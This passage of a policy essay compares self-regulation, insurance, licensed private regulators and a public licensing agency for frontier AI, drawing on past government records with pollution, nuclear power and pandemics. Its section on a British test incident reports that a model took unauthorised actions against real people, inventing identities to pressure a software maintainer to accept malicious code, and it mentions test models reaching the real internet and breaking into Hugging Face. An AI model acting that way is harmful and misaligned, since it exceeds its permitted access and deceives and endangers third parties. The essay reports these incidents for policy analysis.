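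Winston's 2006 book, relying largely on estimates from 1990, found only small net benefits from controls on industrial air pollution. Later research tied fine particles to many more deaths. By 2025 he was calling the air pollution rules "expensive successes", a description the evidence supports. *Looking Back at 50 Years of the Clean Air Act*, by Aldy, Auffhammer and colleagues, reviewed studies of how the rules had worked in practice. It found that permit trading cut emissions further and more cheaply than conventional mandates, but still fell short of textbook ideals.

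A later government can undo such a success. Feldscher (2026), in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*, reports that the agency has stopped putting a dollar value on better health when it sets pollution limits. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, published in November 2026, estimates that repealing standards for cars and power plants will cause about $780 billion in losses from dirtier air, on top of the damage from climate change. The people saved by clean air do not know that it saved them, so they are unlikely to lobby for the rules.

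### Nuclear safety

Nuclear regulators have been accused of both excessive strictness and excessive laxity, and there is evidence for both charges.

Nobody outside a plant is known to have died of radiation from an accident at a US commercial reactor, even though one at Three Mile Island partly melted in 1979. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson (2007) estimated in *Electricity Generation and Health* that coal power in Europe caused about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution, while nuclear power caused fewer than 0.1. If safety rules make nuclear plants so expensive that companies burn coal instead, the rules can cause more deaths than they prevent. US regulators authorised no new reactors between 1978 and 2012. The two they then approved in Georgia cost about $35 billion, compared with an original estimate of $14 billion.

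Economists and engineers disagree about how much of the cost of building nuclear reactors comes from regulation. Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) found in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* that labour supervision and other items outside the standard reactor hardware contributed more than half of the rise in American costs from 1976 to 1987. Safety rules explained only part of the later rise in the cost of containment buildings. Nobody can observe how an unregulated industry would have performed, because private companies have run American reactors under the Price-Anderson Act's cap on liability from the start.

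Other governments were too lax. Soviet officials knew by 1983 that inserting the control rods could briefly increase the power of reactors like Chernobyl's, but did not properly warn the operators. One of Chernobyl's reactors exploded in 1986. About 30 people died within months, and the World Health Organization and other agencies later estimated that up to 4,000 of the most exposed people would eventually die of the radiation. The state designed, owned and inspected the reactor, so no separate body had an interest in exposing the flaw. A private company owned Japan's Fukushima plant, which melted down after a tsunami in 2011, but a parliamentary inquiry blamed the disaster on collusion between the company, the regulators and the government.

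Japan then shut down its remaining reactors, and electricity prices rose. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimated that the higher prices led people to use less heating in cold weather, causing at least 1,280 deaths in 21 cities between 2011 and 2014. The accident had led to about 1,232 deaths, nearly all from the evacuation. The comparison leaves out any accidents that the shutdown prevented, and nobody knows how many that would be. But it suggests that a government that was too relaxed before a disaster can become too cautious after it.

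### Pandemics

Governments had long known that a serious pandemic was likely, and many thought they were ready. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first and Britain second among 195 countries for preparedness. More than 1.1 million Americans then died of covid-19.

In February 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control sent out a faulty test for Covid-19, and for most of that month federal rules kept other laboratories from using their own tests. South Korea had approved a private company's test in the first days of February. The US government had also never replaced most of the roughly 85 million protective masks that its emergency stockpile gave out during the 2009 flu pandemic. A British public inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because its plans assumed influenza.

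The testing delay was a government failure in the strict sense, because officials stopped private laboratories from doing something useful. The shortage of masks was different because hospitals were free to build up their own reserves. But storing masks for an emergency costs money every year, and few hospitals had stored enough. The mask shortage looks like one of the cases where, as Komesar put it, institutions fail together.

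Once the danger was obvious, governments did much better. Private companies developed most of the covid vaccines, but governments took on much of the financial risk by paying for them before anyone knew which would work. American regulators authorised the first one 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. In *Global Impact of the First Year of COVID-19 Vaccination*, Watson and colleagues (2022) estimated with a mathematical model that vaccines prevented 14.4 million covid deaths in their first year.

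Governments can also prepare for a disaster that never comes. In 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that did not happen, and doctors linked the vaccine to several hundred cases of a rare paralysis. (Insurers had refused to cover the manufacturers, so Congress took over their liability.) But preparing too little seems more common. In 2021, while people were still dying of covid, the White House asked for about $65 billion to prepare for future pandemics, and Congress provided little of it, as one would expect from Healy and Malhotra's findings. Governments were much better at responding than at preparing, but a response cannot help if a disaster leaves no survivors.

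### Whether officials could carry out AI rules

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) examined disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, the four measures people most often propose for AI. They asked whether each measure suits the harm it is meant to prevent, and whether officials have the technical knowledge and institutions to carry it out. They did not measure how agencies perform.

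They found two kinds of mismatch. First, a measure may not fit the harm. If the worry is that a criminal will use an AI model to make a pathogen, checking orders for synthetic DNA might help more than regulating AI. Second, the goals of a measure may conflict. A company needs data about people's race to test whether its system treats races equally, but a strict privacy rule might stop it from collecting that data.

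All four measures also face practical problems. The government has to decide which agency is in charge, keep the rules from spreading to all sorts of software, and find standards that experts accept. Finding standards is hardest for licensing, because an official who grants a licence has to decide beforehand that a model is safe enough. Registration requires much less, since officials only need to know which models exist and who is responsible for them. Two years later, *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* describes similar problems: AI still has no widely adopted technical standards, companies' trade secrets hinder auditors, and courts have little experience with the kind of evidence that AI produces.

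Guha and colleagues recommend that governments design AI rules around what officials can do, rather than leave AI alone. Their analysis weakens the case for licensing more than the case for reporting, but even reporting needs officials who can tell a good report from an empty one, as California's experience with xAI suggests.

### The American release controls

The US executive order of June 2026 set out what it called a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to new models. Just Security pointed out that the order also disclaimed compulsory licensing, which the president could not lawfully have created without statutory authority. But officials could still stop a release through export-control law, as they did with Fable 5 and a second Anthropic model on 12 June. Two weeks later, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release GPT-5.6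 only to organisations the government had vetted. OpenAI said it did not want this to become the normal procedure.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) both concluded that the voluntary scheme was compulsory in practice, though the first think tank is on the right and the second is on the left.

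A government can therefore act on AI within days, and critics who stress its slowness should take this into account. But other aspects of its conduct support the critics. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes interventions in particular companies without clear rules, and the Brennan Center (2026) called the ban on foreign users of Fable 5 "chaotic". The James Madison Institute fears that an administration that can hold up a company's revenue will demand concessions unrelated to safety.

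Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the government was punishing Anthropic for trying to limit how the military could use its models. Lee (2026) observes in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that the restriction on GPT-5.6 showed officials had not singled out one company. A feud is therefore less likely to be the whole explanation, though hostility may still have affected how officials treated Anthropic.

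The White House has kept its framework for testing AI models secret. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that officials met their 1 August deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. It was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Joe Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, describes a lawsuit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy to obtain it. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the White House cyber office later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

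Anthropic had released a model that alarmed the government, but it also argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. OpenAI complied with a restriction it disliked. None of this shows whether the controls made anyone safer. Anthropic's two models were available again on 1 July, after 19 days, perhaps because somebody had fixed a serious problem or because there had never been one. As long as the framework stays secret, outsiders cannot estimate how well the one American system for reviewing models before release performs, or compare it with alternatives.

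### The British test incident

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models with the cooperation of their developers. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that went wrong in July 2026. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, after giving them internet access and switching off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. In ten runs, models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

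In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

The activity began on 25 July. AISI's general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic on 28 July, and AISI stopped the tests within about an hour. It had no monitoring designed to watch the models as they worked, and it admitted it had been too slow to reconsider internet access as models improved. Some runs also contained faulty instructions that led the model to treat the task as impossible within the rules. AISI published all of this, told the people affected, and planned an outside review. In October it published a further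 investigation of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

An expert public agency had made a dangerous mistake, but private testers made similar ones. Anthropic found four incidents in hacking tests built by an outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test the same summer. These cases are too few, and the tests too different, to show whether public or private testers are more careful. They also do not show how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use, where the filters are on.

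They do show that a government can hire people who understand the technology and can publish its own errors. Anthropic published its incidents too, but LawAI argues that voluntary reporting by companies has proved insufficient and wants the law to require it. AISI was open in the same months that the American government was secretive, so a prediction about government in general may be wrong about a particular agency.

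### The cryptography disclosures

In December 2026, *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies found the danger first and informed the US government before the public. They did not name the algorithms or reveal their methods, and they said there was no immediate threat.

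The public agencies responded quickly. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), the NSA had three days earlier urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to newer standards. After a briefing from the United States, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was valid. The New York Times reported that the NSA had also asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team in contact with the agency. The companies' statement did not announce a pause.

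This is a good example of private restraint, since both companies kept the methods secret without a licensing agency telling them to. But restraint was also in their interest, because they depend on secure networks as much as anyone and the flaws were not in their own products. If either company discovered a dangerous ability in a model it was about to sell, it would lose money by reporting it, so their restraint here is weak evidence of what they would do in that situation.

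The NSA's motives are also unclear. It protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones, and a secret weakness in widely used cryptography could help it break in. Its request may have been a sensible precaution, an attempt to keep the weakness for its own use, or both. Secrecy keeps criminals from using the discovery, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how the companies and the agency handled it.

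### How far the record predicts failure on catastrophic risk

The clearest government failures that Winston documents, such as tariffs and farm supports, are weak evidence about catastrophic AI risk. Those policies benefit an organised group and correct no serious market failure, whereas a developer that endangers strangers creates a real externality. Winston's findings on externalities are more relevant. Governments often reduced the harm but paid too much to do it, which would be a tolerable result for a very large risk.

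But the success with air pollution depended on conditions that AI lacks. The table compares the four dangers.

| Danger | Can officials measure it? | How often can they learn from harm? | Who has to change their behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air pollution | Yes, with instruments | Constantly | Known factories and carmakers |
| Nuclear accidents | Fairly well | A few serious accidents in 70 years | Known plant operators |
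| Pandemics | Poorly until one starts | A few times a century | Nearly everyone |
| Catastrophic AI risk | Poorly so far | Small incidents often, catastrophes never | A few leading developers, then anyone who can copy them |

AI risk most resembles pandemic risk in how well governments can measure it and learn from experience, and governments prepared badly for pandemics even though they knew about the danger. AI also resembles finance before 2007, because the industry changes faster than its rules. AI regulators have one advantage over health officials, since the most capable models come from a few companies that regulators can identify and inspect, as they can with nuclear plants. That advantage shrinks as other developers catch up.

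Governments' ordinary record is therefore good evidence that an AI agency would cost more than it should, fall behind the technology and listen too much to large companies, but much weaker evidence that it would fail to reduce the risk at all. The record also doesn't favour the market by default, because hospitals also ran out of masks and private testers also let their models get onto the internet.

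The most worrying precedents are cases where the state itself increased the danger, such as Sverdlovsk, Chernobyl and the tool stolen from the NSA. In each case, a government was building or running something dangerous and kept its faults secret. A government could also make a catastrophe more likely by hurrying developers to build weapons or hiding the results of its own tests. An agency that only reads companies' safety reports might waste money and miss things, but it would not by itself increase the risk.

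## A worked comparison of four arrangements

Governments have reduced some dangers and created others, so we can't decide how to control AI from their record alone. Demsetz asked us to compare real options, which is easiest to do one risk at a time. The risk in this example is that someone uses an AI model to start a pandemic within ten years.

There are many options besides leaving developers alone or putting officials in charge. In *Rules for Robots*, the economist James Broughel lists nine for self-driving cars, including doing nothing, voluntary guidelines for testing, an industry body that enforces its own standards, new liability laws, a public database of accidents, and compulsory tests before release. Broughel, who works for the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, warns against comparing only variants of a single measure.

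Many existing institutions combine private and public control. In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman point out that American railways agreed among themselves on time zones and track gauges. After the crash of 1929, Congress created a federal commission to oversee the stock exchanges but let them keep regulating their own members. A private body now regulates thousands of brokerage firms under the commission's supervision.

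The comparison covers self-regulation under present tort law, compulsory insurance, private regulators licensed by the government, and a public licensing agency. Each is specific enough to set up, as the earlier checklist requires.

### Self-regulation and compulsory insurance

Under self-regulation, each developer decides how to test and protect its models, and anyone harmed can sue. A few states also make developers publish their safety plans. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) calls tort law the current American default for governing frontier AI.

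The default has faults even when a developer can pay. Ball notes that most tort cases end in dismissal or a settlement, so they give other courts little guidance. By most estimates, only about half the money awarded reaches the victims, compared with about 85% under the federal scheme for people injured by vaccines. It is also uncertain how much a developer would owe for a pandemic that one of its customers started on purpose.

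Voluntary promises can lapse too. Broughel commends OpenAI for pledging a fifth of its computing power to safety research, but OpenAI disbanded the team created for this work less than a year after announcing the team.

Under compulsory insurance, a few leading developers would have to buy cover against catastrophes from an insurer that inspected them and charged more for greater risk. Trout prefers this to newer schemes, which seem to him to "reinvent the wheel", because insurance is a mature industry that governments already know how to regulate. But that experience comes from other industries, and no insurer has yet supervised a developer for the risk of a pandemic. Trout also says he cannot compare insurance in depth with licensing or direct supervision, so his article makes only part of Demsetz's comparison.

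### Private regulators licensed by the government

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose a market in regulation itself. It would work in five steps:

1. The government decides what result it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. Companies and nonprofits apply for licences to act as regulators, and have to show that their methods achieve that result.
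3. Every developer has to hire one of the licensed regulators, which can set rules, inspect the developer and fine it.
4. Developers can switch regulators, so the regulators compete to do the job cheaply and efficiently.
5. The government audits the results and can suspend or revoke a regulator's licence.

The scheme is meant to solve two problems. Legislatures and agencies struggle to turn a goal such as "safe AI" into technical requirements. Companies can do this better, but nobody elected them to decide how much risk the public should bear. In a regulatory market, officials would choose the goals and private regulators would look for ways to reach them. A private regulator that invented a better test could make money from it, and Hadfield and Clark think this would attract talent and investment that public agencies cannot.

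One of the proposal's examples is the risk of biological weapons. The government would announce a date by which every frontier developer had to hire a licensed team of testers. A panel of experts would license only teams whose work justified "high confidence" that a model would not help terrorists produce dangerous toxins. The panel would decide what counted as high confidence, review the teams often at first, and add more precise standards as it learned.

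Officials can count car accidents and revoke a regulator's licence if its clients have too many, but they cannot wait for a pandemic before they act. The panel would have to judge in advance whether a team's tests were good enough, much as a public agency would have to judge a model. Hadfield and Clark reply that officials would need to watch only five or ten regulators instead of perhaps 1,000 companies. That would reduce officials' work in an industry with many companies, but only a handful build the most capable models. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that two or three developers would be too few to support competing regulators.

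Ball's plan is voluntary. A government commission would license several private bodies, and a developer could ask one of them for certification. The body would publish safety standards and audit the developer every year. In return, nobody could sue the developer in tort for harm done by customers who misused its models. The developer would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the body withdrew its certificate. The protection would not cover harm done by a model that escaped from the developer's own computers.

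Ball argues that a developer should not have to answer for everything its customers do, just as the victims of a telephone fraud cannot sue the telephone company. He imagines a world of apes in which somebody finds a spring whose water gives drinkers human intelligence. If the finder were liable for everything the drinkers later did with their intelligence, nobody would sell the water.

Ball also compares his plan with a central regulator. Doctors, lawyers, teachers and other groups whose work AI threatens would lobby a single powerful agency to slow AI down. Congress might also underfund the agency, as it has underfunded the office that enforces export controls on AI chips, even though both parties support those controls. He asks why people who distrust monopolies elsewhere accept one in regulation.

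These are comparative arguments of the kind Demsetz wanted, but the telephone analogy has a weakness. Ball observes that industries with this protection are often among the most heavily regulated, whereas his plan would give AI developers the protection in exchange for regulation they could choose to avoid. The protection would also remove the threat of a lawsuit over a pandemic, so a weak private regulator could leave the public less safe than it is now. As a possible remedy, Ball suggests limiting full protection to smaller harms, such as those below $500 million.

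### Shopping for the laxest regulator

The main objection to both plans is that developers will choose the least demanding regulator. Hadfield and Clark point to the credit-rating agencies, which gave high ratings to the securities that failed in 2008, and to the US aviation authority, which had too little money to oversee Boeing properly before two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed.

Hadfield and Clark answer that regulators would not compete on safety, because each would have to meet the government's standard to keep its licence. Rivals would also have a reason to report a regulator that cheated. Ball relies on a harsher penalty. If the commission revoked a negligent regulator's licence, all of its clients, including those that had behaved well, would lose their protection from lawsuits. Developers would therefore have a reason to avoid a regulator known to be lax.

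Whether this works depends on how likely the penalty is. In an invented example, a strict regulator costs a developer $300 million a year in fees and delays, a lax one costs $100 million, and protection from lawsuits is worth $500 million a year. The lax regulator saves the developer $200 million a year, so Ball's penalty deters the developer from choosing it only if the annual chance of revocation is above 40%. Under Hadfield and Clark's plan, a developer could not operate without a regulator. If an interruption would cost it $5 billion, any chance of revocation above 4% would be enough. But officials might hesitate to revoke a licence when that would cut off millions of customers, and developers would know this.

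The government could also assign regulators to developers, perhaps by lot. That would stop developers from shopping for a regulator, but a regulator that did not have to win clients would have less reason to cut its costs or invent better tests.

Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* is more hopeful about reputation. It compares AI auditors with accounting firms and notes that Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving the accounts of the fraudulent energy company Enron. The collapse gave other accountants a reason to be careful, but only after Enron's investors had lost their money, and a pandemic would do far more harm than Enron did.

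American states have begun to build parts of such a system. In September 2026 California enacted two laws on AI auditing. One creates a voluntary framework, starting in January, for independent organisations that assess AI systems (Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). These organisations will have to show expertise, credible methods and independence from the companies they assess. The senator's summary doesn't mention protection from lawsuits, the reward that Ball's plan depends on. The other law requires a state registry of auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered people from doing the audits it covers (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). OpenAI supported both laws, while a software trade association said they would further fragment AI rules. Virginia has asked a commission to recommend a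 licensing law.

Independence is already a problem. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the research group METR investigated. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the inquiry used $400,000 worth of AI processing, on credits that OpenAI paid for. An investigator that needs a company's product to examine that company is not fully independent of it, though this does not show that METR was lenient. Good tests are also scarce. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) notes that it is still "notoriously difficult" to design evaluations that reliably measure what they are supposed to.

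Some people who propose private regulators also have a stake in the outcome. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be one of the regulated companies. Freedman runs Fathom, the nonprofit that promotes licensed verifiers, and Ball was a fellow there when he published his plan. Their arguments may still be right, but a public choice economist would ask the same questions about these proponents as about officials who propose a new agency.

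### A public licensing agency

Under the fourth arrangement, a developer would need an official's approval before releasing a model above some capability level. The nearest American example is the system that grew out of the June 2026 executive order. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains that the order tells the national security agencies to build a secret benchmark of models' hacking ability. Developers may then ask whether an unreleased model is capable enough to fall under the framework. A proper licensing law would make the review compulsory, cover biological dangers as well as hacking, and set out what a developer had to prove and how it could appeal.

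One clear advantage of an agency over private regulators is that developers cannot replace it with a more lenient one. It can also use secret information about weapons that a government would not share with a private company. It would probably have the same faults that other agencies have shown. Broughel would consider a licensing system only if its supporters showed a clear path to success, made allowances for small companies and made it easy to repeal, for instance with an expiry date.

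### The comparison in figures

The four arrangements can be compared with a simple rule:

total cost = chance of catastrophe × loss + cost of the arrangement.

All the figures below are invented. Each probability covers the full ten years. The cost of an arrangement includes salaries, fees and paperwork, as well as the benefits people lose when useful models arrive late. It counts only what the arrangement adds to the existing cost of self-regulation, so the figure for self-regulation is zero.

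The table gives the total cost for three sizes of loss. The middle loss, $20 trillion, is a little more than the estimated cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. The largest, $100 trillion, is close to the world's annual output.

| Arrangement | Chance of catastrophe | Cost ($ billion) | Total if the loss is $5 trillion ($ billion) | Total if it is $20 trillion ($ billion) | Total if it is $100 trillion ($ billion) |
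|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation and tort law | 2% | 0 | 100 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Compulsory insurance | 1.7% | 30 | 115 | 370 | 1,730 |
| Licensed private regulators | 1.6% | 60 | 140 | 380 | 1,660 |
| Public licensing agency | 1.5% | 100 | 175 | 400 | 1,600 |

Self-regulation has the lowest total for a $5 trillion loss, insurance for a $20 trillion loss and the agency for a $100 trillion loss. Private regulators have the lowest total only when the loss is between $30 trillion and $40 trillion.

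Two people could therefore agree about how well every institution works and still choose different arrangements, because they disagree about how bad the pandemic would be. Neither would be committing the nirvana fallacy, because none of the four arrangements is ideal. Even the agency leaves a 1.5% chance of disaster.

### The size of the loss and the direction of the effect

In the table, the case for a public agency gets stronger as the possible loss grows, but only because the agency was assumed to have the lowest chance of catastrophe. A larger loss makes a difference in risk between two institutions matter more, but it is not evidence about which institution has the lower risk.

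An agency could create risks of its own. Somebody might steal the secret tests it uses to check AI models for dangerous biological knowledge, or the agency might hide a model's danger because the military wanted the model. Broughel adds that strict controls could hold back careful companies while rogue states or terrorists caught up.

Suppose that such effects add a 0.5% chance of an equally large catastrophe. The total chance under the agency rises from 1.5% to 2%, the same as under self-regulation. The agency's total cost is then $200 billion for a $5 trillion loss, $500 billion for a $20 trillion loss and $2,100 billion for a $100 trillion loss. That is $100 billion more than self-regulation in each case, because people pay for the agency and get no reduction in risk.

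The next table gives the agency's total cost minus that of self-regulation. A negative number means that the agency is better.

| Chance of catastrophe that the agency adds | Difference if the loss is $5 trillion ($ billion) | Difference if it is $20 trillion ($ billion) | Difference if it is $100 trillion ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +75 | 0 | −400 |
| 0.25 percentage points | +87.5 | +50 | −150 |
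| 0.5 percentage points | +100 | +100 | +100 |
| 0.75 percentage points | +112.5 | +150 | +350 |

In the last row, a larger loss makes the agency look worse. The severity of a pandemic is therefore a reason to choose the institution carefully, but it doesn't show that the agency is the right choice. An advocate of the agency also needs evidence about what officials would do.

The added risk can come from an unlikely outcome. A one in ten chance that the agency turns out badly enough to add five percentage points has the same average effect as a certain increase of half a point. The added catastrophe could also be of another kind, such as a lasting tyranny, if people thought it equally bad.

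Critics have to meet the same requirement. A critic who says that an agency might increase the danger has only named a possibility, and the second table shows how much the size of the effect matters. If the agency adds only 0.25 points, it is still the better choice for a $100 trillion loss. The other arrangements can backfire too. Insurance can make a developer careless, and so can Ball's protection from lawsuits if the private regulators are lax.

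### Other assumptions

The results also depend on the remaining figures. Each row of this table changes one assumption from the original comparison and gives the arrangement with the lowest total.

| Changed assumption | Best if the loss is $5 trillion | Best if it is $20 trillion | Best if it is $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Self-regulation | Insurance | Agency |
| Insurers inspect badly, so the chance under insurance is 1.95% | Self-regulation | Private regulators | Agency |
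| The agency delays useful medicines, so it costs $300 billion | Self-regulation | Insurance | Private regulators |
| The agency is very good at its job, so the chance under it is 1% | Self-regulation | Agency | Agency |
| Every chance is ten times smaller | Self-regulation | Self-regulation | Self-regulation and insurance tie |

The last row describes somebody who thinks advocates greatly exaggerate the danger. Dividing every chance by ten has the same effect as dividing the loss by ten, so this person should treat a $100 trillion pandemic as the others would treat a $10 trillion one.

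If developers shop for lax regulators and the chance of a loss under private regulation rises to 1.9%, private regulation costs $440 billion for a $20 trillion loss, which is more than self-regulation. For a $100 trillion loss it costs $1,960 billion, slightly less than self-regulation but much more than insurance. Shopping for lax regulators can therefore remove most of the benefit of private regulation, even if the danger never exceeds what it would be under self-regulation.

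Governments could also combine arrangements. Hadfield and Freedman expect insurers to offer lower premiums to developers that pass an independent assessment. Insurance and private regulators together would cost $90 billion. If they prevented entirely different disasters, their reductions in risk would add up, and the chance of disaster would fall to 1.3%. The combination would then have a lower expected total cost than any single arrangement, at $350 billion for a $20 trillion loss and $1,390 billion for a $100 trillion loss. But if the insurer and the regulator relied on the same tests and missed the same dangers, the chance would stay at 1.6%, and the public would pay for a second inspection that didn't reduce the risk.

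### Unbounded losses and Pascal's mugging

A pandemic that killed everyone would be worse than any of the losses in the tables, and some people think that no finite sum could represent it. If the loss is infinite, the rule can't rank the four arrangements, because 2% of infinity and 1.5% of infinity are both infinite and every arrangement has the same total cost.

One way to repair the rule is to ignore costs and choose the arrangement with the lowest chance of extinction. Any reduction in that chance would then justify any cost, so a ban on AI that cost $50 trillion would be better than the agency even if it reduced the chance only from 1.5% to 1.4999999%.

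A large finite loss can have nearly the same effect. American regulators typically value preventing one death at roughly $10 million. At that rate, the deaths of 8 billion people would count as a loss of $80 quadrillion. The chance of catastrophe is only a tenth of a percentage point lower under the agency than under the private regulators, but this difference would be worth $80 trillion, well over half of the world's annual output. The $10 million figure comes from what people in a rich country will give up to avoid small risks, so it is a doubtful guide to what all of humanity would give up to avoid this catastrophe.

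Critics call this way of reasoning Pascal's mugging, after a 2009 story by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to come back with a much larger sum. Pascal thinks this is almost certainly a lie. But however unlikely he thinks the mugger is to keep his promise, the mugger can offer a reward large enough to outweigh that doubt. Someone who always chooses the option with the highest expected value will hand over the wallet, and will base every other choice on tiny chances of vast gains or losses too.

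Broughel fears that talk of extinction will shut down debate about policy in the same way. He advises people to put the cost-benefit calculation aside in such cases and ask for evidence that the problem exists and that the proposed solution would work. The second request is just what Demsetz wanted. The first is harder to satisfy for a catastrophe that has never happened, because the most convincing evidence would be the catastrophe itself. Broughel only presumes that there will be early signs.

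He also argues that "resilience", by which he means relying on markets and growing wealth, should be the default instead of prevention. He lists eight scenarios for artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people at most tasks. Resilience is best in four of them, and either approach could be best in the other four. But in the first four, the technology is impossible or harmless, or no policy could achieve the desired result, so the count is little help in judging a danger that is real and that a policy could reduce. Counting scenarios also treats them all as equally likely.

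Advocates can answer that a 2% chance is much larger than the tiny probabilities the mugger exploits. People insure their houses against fires that are much less likely. Broughel partly agrees, since he accepts the strictest oversight for harms that are fairly likely, devastating and irreversible. His example is software that would probably make it easy for people to produce dangerous pathogens.

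This answer works for the total risk but not always for a particular measure. The chance of a catastrophe may be 2%, while a reporting rule lowers that chance by only one in a million. Advocates can then assign the catastrophe a finite loss, which limits what the rule may cost. If the loss is $100 trillion, a reduction of one in a million is worth $100 million, so the rule is worth having if it costs $20 million but not if it costs $1 billion.

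Advocates can also point out that the benefits of AI might be infinite too, as Winter and Bullock observed, and that a delay could forfeit them, so unbounded stakes do not automatically favour regulation. When both choices carry some chance of an infinite loss, people cannot simply choose the more cautious one and have to estimate which chance is greater. This is hardest when the chances are very small, because a rule that seems to lower the danger by one in a million could easily raise it by as much.
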